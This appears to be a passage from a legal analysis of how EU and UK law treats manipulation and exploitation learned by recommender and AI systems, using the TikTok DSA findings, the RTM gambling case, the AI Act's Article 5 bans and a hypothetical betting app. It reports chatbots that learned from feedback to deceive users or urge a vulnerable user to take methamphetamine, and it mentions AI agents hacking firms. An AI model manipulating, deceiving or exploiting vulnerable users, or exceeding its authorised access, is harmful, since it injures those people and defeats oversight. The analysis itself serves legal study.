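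None of the three rulings sets a threshold for how likely a health condition must be before data "reveals" it. Suppose 5,000 of a platform's 100,000 users are depressed. One pattern inside its model is active for 6,000 users, of whom 2,400 are depressed, and the model shows those 6,000 more advertisements for late-night shopping. A user in that group has a 40% chance of being depressed, compared with 5% for users overall. The model would be wrong about 3,600 people, but under the 2023 ruling those mistakes don't matter. A court would still have to decide whether 40% is enough to "reveal" someone's health. If the figure were 6%, the claim would look weak.

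Somebody would also have to find the pattern, which requires access to the model and a group of users whose health is known. So a regulator who chose Article 26(3) to avoid proving exploitation may still have to prove that the policy tracks the vulnerability, which is one of the hardest parts of the case against the betting app. The regulator would not have to prove the counterfactual or the harm.

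Many vulnerabilities, such as a losing streak, a recent divorce or a large overdraft, aren't sensitive data even if the term is read broadly. Gambling disorder is, because it is a health condition. A model that sends advertisements to anybody who is losing would therefore break the rule only to the extent that chasing losses reveals a disorder.

### A ban on manipulative design, with a large exception

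Article 25 comes closest to banning exploitation outright. Platforms may not design or run an interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise "materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67 describes the banned practices, often called dark patterns, as having this result "either on purpose or in effect". Because the effect alone is enough, the ban would cover a cancellation page that became confusing because the company ran A/B tests and kept whichever version lost the fewest subscribers.

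An Amsterdam court used Article 25 to strengthen Article 38 in October 2025. It ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one. The judge regarded the constant resetting as a dark pattern. Meta said it would appeal.

The second paragraph of Article 25 excludes any practice that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. The directive governs most of what businesses do to sell to consumers, and the GDPR governs most uses of personal data. A feed or offer that adapts to the individual uses personal data by definition, so a company can argue that Article 25 doesn't apply to the designs most likely to exploit people. Lawyers disagree about how much the article still covers.

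Practices that fall outside Article 25 may still be unlawful under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has its own test of material distortion and would apply to the betting app in the EU. A court normally asks how a practice affects the average consumer. But if the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity, the court considers the average member of that group, provided the trader could reasonably have been expected to foresee the effect. That condition brings back something close to negligence. The group test also partly answers a question that American unfairness law leaves open, whether to judge the offers by what a calm customer could resist or by what a susceptible one could.

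### Making the platform look for harm

Articles 34 and 35 apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. A company must assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design, functioning and use of its service at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include actual or foreseeable harm to children's rights, public health, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, which can include testing and changing its recommender.

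Recital 81 gives the example of a risk to children from interfaces that "intentionally or unintentionally exploit the weaknesses and inexperience of minors". Under recital 84, companies should look in particular at their recommender and advertising systems, and under recital 85 they should keep the supporting documents, including data from tests of their algorithms.

These duties remove the advantage of staying ignorant, because failing to check is itself a breach of Article 34. Article 37 also requires an independent auditor to review the company's compliance every year.

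The European Commission, the EU's executive, can find a breach and order changes without showing fault, but it can impose a fine only if the breach was intentional or negligent. The fine can be up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Negligence shouldn't be very hard to establish against a company that failed in its legal duty to look for the problem.

The yearly timetable is a poor fit for learned systems. A platform may retrain its recommender every day, and it isn't obvious that a retrained model counts as a new feature. In a simulation by Krueger and colleagues, a news recommender shifted its users' interests further after the training method changed, even though its objective stayed the same. A real platform could make a change like that in February without anyone assessing it until the following year.

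The Commission first used these duties against addictive design in 2024. TikTok had launched a rewards programme in its TikTok Lite app that gave users points, exchangeable for vouchers, for things like watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings on April 22, alleging that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks before the launch. It did not have to show that any user had become addicted. By August, according to EU Reporter (2024), TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

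### The findings against TikTok

The case against TikTok's main app, which about 170 million people in the EU use, is much larger. The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024 and on February 6, 2026 announced a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the DSA. In the European Parliament briefing *Addictive design on online platforms*, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) call this the first enforcement action to focus on a platform's harmful architecture rather than on illegal content, data protection or competition.

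The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It preliminarily finds that TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm its users, including minors and vulnerable adults, and that it disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also finds that TikTok's safeguards don't seem to work, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

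It based these views on TikTok's own risk reports and internal data, the company's answers to its questions, published research and interviews with experts, including some on behavioural addiction. In March, Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), by the legal scholars Eva Lievens, Vita Shala and Valerie Verdoodt, noted that the findings themselves were still unpublished. The announcement makes the cautious causal claim that constant rewards put users into "autopilot mode", which research shows "may lead to compulsive behaviour". That would be weak evidence that TikTok had injured any particular teenager, but it is much better suited to Article 34, which requires only that the harm be foreseeable. The complaint about ignored indicators looks stronger, because TikTok had the figures on night-time use and a regulator can check whether its risk reports analysed them.

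*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, according to the article, so a maximum fine could be about $11 billion.

A second set of findings, issued on November 6, 2026, concerns what the Commission calls rabbit holes and is closer to the problem of a learned policy. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the "For You" feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says this can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission again faults the risk assessment and the safeguards, and doesn't allege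 that TikTok chose to pursue sad people. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok had identified some of these risks itself but, according to investigators, had not analysed them properly. In a negligence case, the fact that TikTok had identified them would be good evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

The proposed remedies would also change the optimizer's objective, while most of the ones from February would limit how long people are exposed to it. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos and to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly. This might not be enough, because a depressed teenager may press "like" on bleak videos, and the simulated chatbots that learned to target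 vulnerable users did so from approval ratings, not from time spent. TikTok said the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives people direct control over what they see. The Commission had already judged one of those controls, a "not interested" button, ineffective.

The Commission had not reached a final decision in either case when it issued the November findings. Chan describes the February findings as still preliminary, and TikTok can respond to both sets before the Commission decides. Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026) covers separate findings that the Commission had issued in July.

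Meta has faced a similar investigation since May 2024 over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children and lead them down rabbit holes. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both platforms used dark patterns in their tools for reporting illegal content, which is a separate issue from addictive design. Officials told reporters in November 2026 that the TikTok case was the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, so the regulators had apparently not yet made such a finding against Meta.

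### What counts as addictive?

The DSA's recitals mention behavioural addiction, but the law doesn't define it. The law firm Slaughter and May asks how platforms can comply while pursuing the legitimate aim of attracting and engaging users. Barhebréus, in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, thinks the Commission is prepared to make the complex judgements required but warns against underestimating the legal and practical difficulties. The Commission's indicators don't settle whether use is addictive, because a 16-year-old who watches videos at 1 a.m. may be unable to stop or may just be on holiday.

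Articles 34 and 35 can work to some extent without a precise definition, because a company can investigate whether heavy night-time use harms people without deciding what to call it. But the company also needs to know when it has done enough. For minors, the Commission answers this fairly concretely in its 2025 guidelines on Article 28, which requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Under the guidelines, according to Verfassungsblog, platforms should turn off autoplay and push notifications by default, silence notifications during sleeping hours, and not expose minors to endless scrolling or to notifications timed to win back their attention. The Commission only encourages platforms to extend these measures to adults.

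Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues for binding design rules instead of case-by-case fixes. She cites two Amnesty International studies in which TikTok's feed drew children who engaged with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Binding rules would be clearer, and a company could check its own compliance. However, a rule that lists features can't easily cover a harmful pattern that a model learns later, whereas a duty to assess risks might. The Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act that would address addictive design more generally.

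### The gambler who clicked "accept"

Privacy law covers companies that the DSA doesn't, including betting firms. It often depends on whether people consented to the use of their data, so a regulator can act without proof of exploitation. In September 2024, Britain's data regulator reprimanded Sky Betting and Gaming for processing people's data through advertising cookies without their consent, although it found no evidence that the firm had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

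RTM, the problem gambler who sued the same firm, tried to go further by arguing that his addiction had made his clicks to accept its cookies and marketing meaningless. Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, so the English judges were interpreting essentially European law, which requires the company to prove consent.

The system described at trial was much like the invented betting app. Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that the firm kept around 500 continuously updated data points on each tracked customer. It used models of customer behaviour to measure its marketing, and the judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, described "something of a continuous feedback loop". The models had labelled RTM "high-value". The firm's own witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be among those most at risk of harm.

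In January 2025 Collins Rice ruled for RTM. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), she considered what he had understood, how freely he had decided, and what the firm could prove. He had clicked "accept and close" without reading the terms, and his gambling had impaired his autonomy "to a real degree". His consent therefore fell short even if nobody at the firm knew about his condition. That is close to strict liability, because a company could run a clear consent page and still break the law whenever a customer had a hidden addiction. Collins Rice tried to limit the consequences by confining her decision to the facts and period of the case.

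The Court of Appeal rejected this approach in April 2026 in favour of an objective test. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) gives one of the court's reasons: no company could guarantee compliance with a test based on customers' inner states. The court also rejected part of the factual account. According to Warby, Collins Rice was not entitled to find that the firm had used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing, and was wrong to conclude that profiling him for marketing was necessarily unlawful.

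The judgment left open a separate challenge based on fairness, because personal data must be processed fairly as well as lawfully. In a remark that isn't binding, Lord Justice Warby said that processing might be unfair if the company "knew or should have known" that something had compromised the customer's ability to choose. RTM's claims of unfair processing remain undecided, and the case was due to return to the High Court. On September 28, 2026, the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) recorded that RTM had permission for part of a further appeal. One question he has raised is whether consent has a subjective element after all.

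As things stand, a firm that didn't know about a customer's addiction can rely on his consent, but it may still lose on fairness if it ought to have known. That can be hard to prove in English courts. In the Court of Appeal's *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)*, another gambler's negligence claim depended on overturning a finding that Betfair neither knew nor should have known about his problem. *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) reports that a November 2026 ruling about Luke Ashton, a customer who died by suicide, narrowed the circumstances in which a court can hold that an operator knew of a disorder. A claimant could reply that the firm ought to have learned something from 500 data points, especially if its models used them to predict his behaviour.

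The same data can protect people. Sky Betting had a system for suppressing marketing to high-risk customers, and a ban on all profiling would have removed it too. Article 26(3) is narrower, since it restricts only how platforms present advertisements. Even so, a platform that hides betting advertisements from people it believes to be addicted is using health data to choose who sees them, and a literal reading might make that a breach. A fixed limit on losses would avoid this problem because it doesn't require guessing about anyone's health. But Sky Betting's system relied on financial triggers, and it never flagged RTM because the firm had set them too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was gambling all the money he could find.

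## When does the EU AI Act forbid manipulation that nobody intended?

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful behaviour. The European Commission thinks this covers systems that learned to manipulate without anyone wanting them to. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company meant harm, but it must prove that the system substantially distorted what people did, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to follow. A second ban protects certain vulnerable groups, but many of the betting app's late-night customers probably don't belong to any of them.

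### The two bans side by side

Both bans are in Article 5(1) of the Act and have applied since February 2, 2025. Each has four conditions, and a regulator must establish all of them:

| Condition | Point (a): manipulation | Point (b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it | The same |
| Method | The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques | The system exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
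| Distortion | The objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they otherwise wouldn't have | The objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Significant harm to that person or another, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

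According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), there must also be a plausible causal link between the method and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The bans apply to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and to deployers, who use one. If the betting firm bought its model from a vendor, each could be responsible for its own part. A regulator needs much more proof under these bans than under the Digital Services Act's advertising rules, which a platform can break without influencing anybody.

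### Does "purposefully" require a purpose?

The wording of point (a) leaves it unclear whether manipulation must be intended. A "purposefully manipulative" technique seems to mean one that somebody chose in order to manipulate, yet the ban applies even if distorted behaviour was only the effect.

A defendant could reconcile the two by arguing that the technique must be purposeful but its effect need not be. Suppose a games company deliberately has an AI system produce near misses on a prize wheel, because near misses keep people playing, and some players spend their rent money. The company chose a manipulative technique on purpose but did not intend the ruinous spending. On this reading, the betting firm would escape the ban because nobody there chose a technique.

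The European Commission's guidelines call a technique purposefully manipulative if somebody designed it to undermine people's free choice or if it objectively aims to do so. The aim can be the system's own, because the Act's definition of an AI system allows for implicit objectives that nobody programmed. The Commission therefore applies the ban to systems that "manipulate individuals without any human intending them to do so".

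The drafting history gives this some support. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, and the legislators replaced those words with "with the objective, or the effect". Under recital 29, which explains these bans, they can also apply when a company did not intend the significant harm.

But a defendant would have good arguments too. The Commission wants Article 5 read narrowly, because breaches of it interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. The Commission's interpretation also leaves the word "purposefully" with very little meaning. Its view is probably still more likely to prevail than the defendant's because of the words "or the effect", but the question will stay open until the Court of Justice rules on it.

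The uncertainty is smaller for deception, which the guidelines treat as a separate technique that need not be used "purposefully". The ban is therefore easier to apply to a chatbot that learned to lie about failed bookings than to a model that learned when to send a truthful offer.

### Manipulation picked up in training

The guidelines describe several ways in which a system can learn to manipulate people even if its provider doesn't want it to. Its training data may contain many examples of manipulation (the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on this point). Training on human feedback may reinforce manipulative replies because they earn better ratings. A system may also learn to deceive because deception improves its performance.

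The feedback example closely matches the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a therapy chatbot urged a man to take methamphetamine because similar replies had pleased simulated users. On the Commission's reading, good intentions wouldn't exempt a company that released such a chatbot from the ban.

The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that its provider built to encourage healthy habits. The chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise excessively without resting or drinking water. It is foreseeable that some will follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack. The ban applies if the chatbot is capable of distorting behaviour in this way and the provider hasn't taken appropriate measures to prevent the harm.

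According to the guidelines, a system whose manipulation is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Ordinary factual errors by a chatbot may be excused on similar terms, provided the company doesn't offer it for a sensitive use such as health advice. A regulator needn't prove intent, but the test comes close to negligence in practice, because a firm that looked for manipulation and trained against it has a defence it would lack if it had never looked.

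The guidelines don't define "incidental". A sensible test would be whether the behaviour raised the system's score. While the betting model was still sending offers at random, a bonus that reached someone chasing losses was incidental. The thousands of 1 a.m. offers that came later were not, because training reinforced them for the extra $9.

It is also unclear which precautions are appropriate. The Commission recommends following industry standards and state-of-the-art practice, but in experiments by Williams and colleagues, adding safety examples to the training data barely helped, and standard tests often missed the problem. A provider that relied on those methods in 2024 could plausibly say that it had done what careful companies did. That defense becomes less plausible as such results become better known.

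### Where "material distortion" comes from

The AI Act takes its idea of distortion from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general consumer protection law of 2005. The directive defines material distortion as using a practice to appreciably impair a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a transactional decision they would not have taken otherwise. Point (a) repeats this almost word for word but extends it from transactions to any behaviour. The Commission tells regulators to draw inspiration from the directive, so case law on the directive is probably the best guide to how judges will read the Act.

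The clearest ruling on intent is the Court of Justice's *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015). A Hungarian cable television customer who wanted to cancel asked which period his last invoice covered. The company said the period ended on February 10, 2011, but it had ended on January 10. He cancelled from the later date, so he had to pay 5,243 forints (about €20) for a period when he was also paying a new provider. The consumer authority fined the company 25,000 forints. A Budapest court set the fine aside because the company had made a clerical error and hadn't meant to mislead him.

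The Court of Justice held that the alleged lack of intent was "entirely irrelevant". The authority didn't have to prove negligence or actual harm either, and it didn't matter that the mistake had affected only one customer. Intent could still influence the size of the penalty.

That helps a regulator facing a company that blames its model, but the case involved a false statement. Under the directive, a false statement that is likely to change a consumer's decision is unfair without proof of carelessness. The betting app's offers are true, so to win under the directive's general ban, a regulator would also have to show that sending them fell short of professional diligence, the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader. The standard is objective, so the regulator wouldn't have to prove what the managers were thinking. But a firm that had tested its model sensibly could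 defend itself by arguing that it met the standard, a defense the cable company didn't have. A separate rule covers traders who exploit a misfortune they know about.

### The average consumer and the gambler

How much a practice distorts behaviour depends on whose behaviour a court considers. The directive's usual standard is an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca*, an Italian court asked whether this average consumer could be irrational.

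The bank presented customers with a loan contract at the same time as an insurance contract that partly covered risks unrelated to the loan. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority argued that the framing made the two contracts look like a single offer. It also stressed that people asking for a loan often need money quickly. When the bank refused to leave seven days between the signatures, the authority fined it €4.7 million.

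The Court of Justice ruled in November 2024 that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. But a bias alone doesn't make a practice unfair; it must be "duly established" that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, consider this a rather high threshold and call the ruling a "cautious" update. This means a regulator would need evidence about the betting app's offers and the people who received them, not just psychological research on chasing losses.

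The directive's rule on vulnerable consumers, Article 5(3), makes this somewhat easier, because it lets a court judge some practices by their foreseeable effect on a group made vulnerable by infirmity, age or credulity. A gambling company would struggle to deny that it could foresee problem gamblers among its customers, but it might deny that it could foresee what its model would do to them. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission reads the list of vulnerabilities broadly, to cover people made vulnerable by their circumstances too, and suggests that a court could judge a highly personalised practice from the viewpoint of a single consumer.

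The European Commission interprets the AI Act similarly. Regulators should normally consider the average individual in the group that the system targets, but they can examine the effect on a specific person when the manipulation is very tailored. They don't need to show that the manipulation affected any particular percentage of people.

### When persuasion becomes distortion

Every successful advertisement changes what somebody does, so the guidelines distinguish distortion from lawful persuasion by whether a system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. They contrast personalised advertising, which isn't manipulative in itself, with an advertising system that secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The betting app does much the same, except that it uses the evening's losses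 instead of emotions and offers a bonus instead of a higher price.

The Commission says an informed decision includes understanding how an AI system may affect one's own behaviour, and the app's customers also seem to lack that understanding. Telling them how the app may affect them might not be enough, because under recital 29, point (a) also covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. Someone chasing losses may be in that position.

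A regulator can act before the distortion happens. The guidelines require sufficient indication that the system is likely or able to cause it, based on scientific knowledge and available information about the system's real-life effects. Simulated customers might help make a case, though a defendant would certainly question whether real gamblers behave like them. Experiments that could distinguish distortion from a welcome offer also raise difficulties.

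### Harm that is significant and foreseeable

Mishcon's *Recital 29* gives the official explanation of significant harm as "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. Under the guidelines, it also matters how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people suffer it, and whether they are especially susceptible. Harm that is minor for most adults may be significant for a child.

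A large number of victims can't make up for small harm to each one, because the Commission expects the effect on each person to be significant. Under American unfairness law, by contrast, overcharging 207,000 customers by about $7 a year was a substantial injury. The betting firm's offers add $900 a year to the average loss-chaser's deposits, in $9 steps. A regulator could add up those steps, since recital 29 includes harm that accumulates over time. Whether $900 is significant would then depend on the customer's means, how much of it they lost and whether the offers also worsened a disorder.

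Under the guidelines, regulators deciding whether harm was "reasonably likely" should consider whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen it, judged by objective technical and scientific standards. The guidelines also state that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but don't specify in which direction. A firm could argue that nobody can trace the harm to its model because the model is opaque, and a regulator could answer that the firm chose to use such a model.

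Recital 29 contains an exception for outside causes. If distorted behaviour results from factors external to the system that the company can't control or reasonably foresee, it may not be possible to assume that the company intended the distortion. Taken literally, this limits only the inference of intent, so it wouldn't help a defendant in a case based purely on effects. But the Commission treats it as a rule about causation, under which harm from such factors doesn't count. Its example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider doesn't know about.

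The betting firm probably wouldn't succeed by arguing that a customer's gambling disorder began long before he downloaded the app. A gambling company can foresee that some customers have the disorder, and it has its own records of the evening's losses. The disorder alone also can't explain why the same customers deposit $9 more when they receive an offer than when they don't.

### Which of the app's customers does point (b) protect?

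Point (b) looks better suited to the betting app, because it is about exploiting vulnerability and doesn't contain the word "purposefully". A regulator also needn't prove that the offers appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, since the Commission assumes that the protected groups already have less of that ability. But the list of groups is short:

| Customer who gets an offer at 1 a.m. | Does point (b) apply? |
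|---|---|
| A retired man whose judgement has declined with age | Yes, if the decline is what makes him susceptible |
| A woman with a long-standing gambling disorder | Arguably, as a disability |
| A man with the same compulsion but no diagnosis | Arguably, but he is harder to identify and his case is harder to prove |
| A woman gambling to escape overwhelming debts | Possibly, because over-indebtedness can be a specific economic situation |
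| Someone who is sad, lonely or angry about tonight's losses | Probably not |

The second and third rows depend on the meaning of disability. The Act borrows its definition from EU accessibility law. That definition covers long-term mental impairments that, together with other barriers, may hinder a person from participating fully in society. It doesn't mention a diagnosis and, unlike American disability law, doesn't expressly exclude compulsive gambling. A severe disorder that has lasted for years could therefore qualify, but six weeks of symptoms almost certainly wouldn't.

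Loneliness and grievances don't count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience them. The person must also be susceptible because they belong to the group. If a man in debt would chase his gambling losses just as hard without the debt, his debt isn't what makes him vulnerable.

Suppose that, of the app's 2,000 loss-chasers, 500 have a long-term disorder and another 300 are deeply in debt. Point (b) could protect at most 800 of them. The other 1,200 receive the same offers from the same policy and may lose just as much. Strümke and colleagues' definition of vulnerability would include many of them, since it covers momentary states. In 2023, the European Parliament wanted to add people's "known or predicted personality traits" to the list, but the final law left those out.

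The European Commission suggests that point (a) can cover purposefully manipulative practices that exploit other weaknesses, such as loneliness. That would work, but people outside the three groups would then depend on the one ban whose wording may require a purpose.

State of mind can also matter under point (b). In the Commission's view, a system that disproportionately hurts poor people only because of biased training data doesn't automatically exploit them. That changes if the system is designed to target them, if it targets a closely correlated proxy such as a postcode, or if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, yet does nothing. The betting model seems closest to targeting by proxy, because the hour and the recent losses stand in for the disorder. If that correlation is weak, a case might depend on what the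 company knew.

### Who can enforce the bans

National regulators enforce both bans, on their own initiative or after a complaint from any affected person. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One factor in setting the fine under the Act is whether the breach was intentional or negligent, so a company that exploited people unknowingly might pay less.

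They will probably start from the Commission's interpretation. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the Commission's list of conditions in *Prohibited practices*. In Denmark, the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) is responsible for both bans, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. In September 2026 the agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices.

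By early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly opened a case under either manipulation ban. The Act's first major test, covered in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

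The AI Office could become important for chatbots and feeds. "Harmful manipulation" is one of the systemic risks under the Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the office was due to gain 38 more enforcement staff, as McNeil (2026) reported in July in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. An amendment that took effect the same summer also expands the office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission originally proposed giving the office oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large platforms, according to a summary on IPEX, a website run by EU parliaments. The new *Article 75c* deals with the office's decisions that a company has broken the rules. National regulators would presumably still oversee a betting app with its own small model.

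### Too high a bar, or too vague a rule?

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the draft's bans set too high a threshold for harm, because harm from manipulation can build up without any single event serious enough to cross it. Legislators partly met this objection. They added financial harm to the physical and psychological harm covered by the draft, and recital 29 of the final text mentions harm that accumulates. A regulator still has to show that the total harm is significant for somebody.

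Defenders of the threshold can argue that milder cases belong under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which does not require significant harm, and that an outright ban with a 7% fine should be reserved for the worst cases. This is a reasonable answer for the betting app, because a deposit is a transaction. It is less convincing for a chatbot that persuades a lonely user to stop seeing friends, because the directive would apply only if a regulator could connect the harm to a decision about the product, such as continuing to pay for it.

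Hinrichs and De Hert discuss a more basic criticism of the directive. Some scholars want the law to treat vulnerability as universal, not as an exceptional status for particular groups, because digital services can detect people's weak moments and even create them. An optimizer fits that description well, since it will use any weakness that raises its score, whether or not the law lists it. But if everyone is vulnerable, a court needs some other way to tell exploitation from ordinary selling.

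Other critics object that companies can't tell what the bans cover. Juan Pablo Bermúdez, Rune Nyrup and colleagues pointed out in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (2023) that the Act doesn't define the term, and worried that a narrow meaning would miss many troubling forms of influence. The Commission's guidelines have since added explanations and dozens of examples, but some of these are unclear. For instance, point (b) doesn't apply to systems that target people by variables, such as phone model, that don't "tangentially correlate" with the vulnerable groups. Read literally, even a faint correlation would bring a variable within the ban, and phone models surely correlate a little with poverty. The Commission presumably meant a close correlation.

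One reply is that European courts have applied the directive's test of material distortion case by case for two decades, and that a model could soon find manipulative techniques missing from an exact list of forbidden ones. But Hinrichs and De Hert expect national courts to disagree about when a bias has distorted behaviour, in which case the same offer might be lawful in one country and not in another.

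The 2026 amendment deals more precisely with unintended results. According to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds bans, which apply from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider can break these bans without intending its system to make such material if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

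A similar rule for manipulation would let a regulator run the betting model on invented customers and check whether it keeps sending bonuses to those who are losing late at night. Nobody would have to decide whether a person or a model had a purpose. The regulator would still need evidence of how the offers affect real people, because a harmful bonus offer, unlike a forbidden image, can't be recognised by itself. The amendment could also help a defendant. Its recitals on Article 5 mention no change to points (a) and (b), so a company could argue that the legislators knew how to cover unintended results explicitly and chose to keep "purposefully".

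## What if the law does require knowledge or intent?

A company can meet a law's knowledge requirement even if nobody chose what its optimizer learned. If managers read results showing whom the system profited from and kept it running, a court can find that they knew. Knowledge is harder to prove if the company never looked, although some laws treat what it should have found out as knowledge. Researchers have proposed tests of whether the software itself intends an outcome. These tests can help explain how a system gets its results, but they don't show what its owners knew.

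### Where a state of mind still matters

A claimant may be able to stop a practice without any evidence of what people were thinking, but need that evidence to win money or to hold an executive responsible. The first four rows of this table follow an overview of its own powers by the FTC (2025):

| What the claimant wants | What they must prove about knowledge |
|---|---|
| Penalties for breaking an FTC rule | The company knew that the practice was unfair or deceptive and that the rule banned it, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew |
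| Penalties for a practice the FTC condemned in a case against someone else | The company actually knew that the practice was unfair or deceptive and unlawful |
| Refunds after the FTC orders a company to stop | A reasonable person would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Refunds after a company breaks an FTC rule | Nothing |
| An executive's personal liability for a company's deception | The executive knew, was recklessly indifferent, or suspected fraud and avoided the truth |
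| Punitive damages in California | Malice, oppression or fraud |
| A finding of undue influence under Article 9(c) of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The trader was aware of the customer's misfortune |

The betting firm currently faces little risk of FTC penalties, because the agency appears to have no rule on offers chosen by a learned model. The maximum penalty was $46,517 per violation in 2022, according to a Congressional Research Service summary hosted by FAS. The app sends 200,000 late-night offers a year to people chasing losses, so if the FTC adopted such a rule and each offer counted as a violation, the theoretical maximum for a year's offers would be over $9 billion. A court would set a far lower figure, since it must consider culpability and ability to pay, but the firm would still have good reason to contest claims about what it knew.

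Without such a rule, the FTC must first win a final order and then bring a second suit for refunds under section 19 of the FTC Act. Under the text on FindLaw, the agency's factual findings in the first case normally bind the court in the second. It would be harder for the FTC to show that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". The app's bonuses are real and its offers are true, so a reasonable manager who saw the 1 a.m. pattern might have thought it ruthless but not dishonest.

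Article 9(c) fits the betting app better. It makes a trader's exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the customer's judgement one factor in deciding whether the trader used undue influence. But the trader must be aware of the misfortune or circumstance. The firm's database records that a customer has lost $300 since dinner, but no employee has read that record. The directive doesn't settle whether stored data counts as awareness. If it does, the firm is aware of every customer's losses. If only a person can be aware, a firm can avoid the rule by automating its marketing.

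### How a court can find that a company knew

Courts rarely have a confession, so they infer what a person knew from the information that person received. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Hoyal & Associates, Inc.* (2021), the Ninth Circuit considered a group of companies that had sent misleading subscription notices. One defendant, Dennis Simpson, had managed the marketing, modelling and data analysis. The judges accepted that he knew of the deception or was recklessly indifferent to it, because he had signed an earlier settlement, received some cease-and-desist letters and been aware of complaints or inquiries from state attorneys general. They cancelled the money judgment for unrelated reasons but upheld the order against him.

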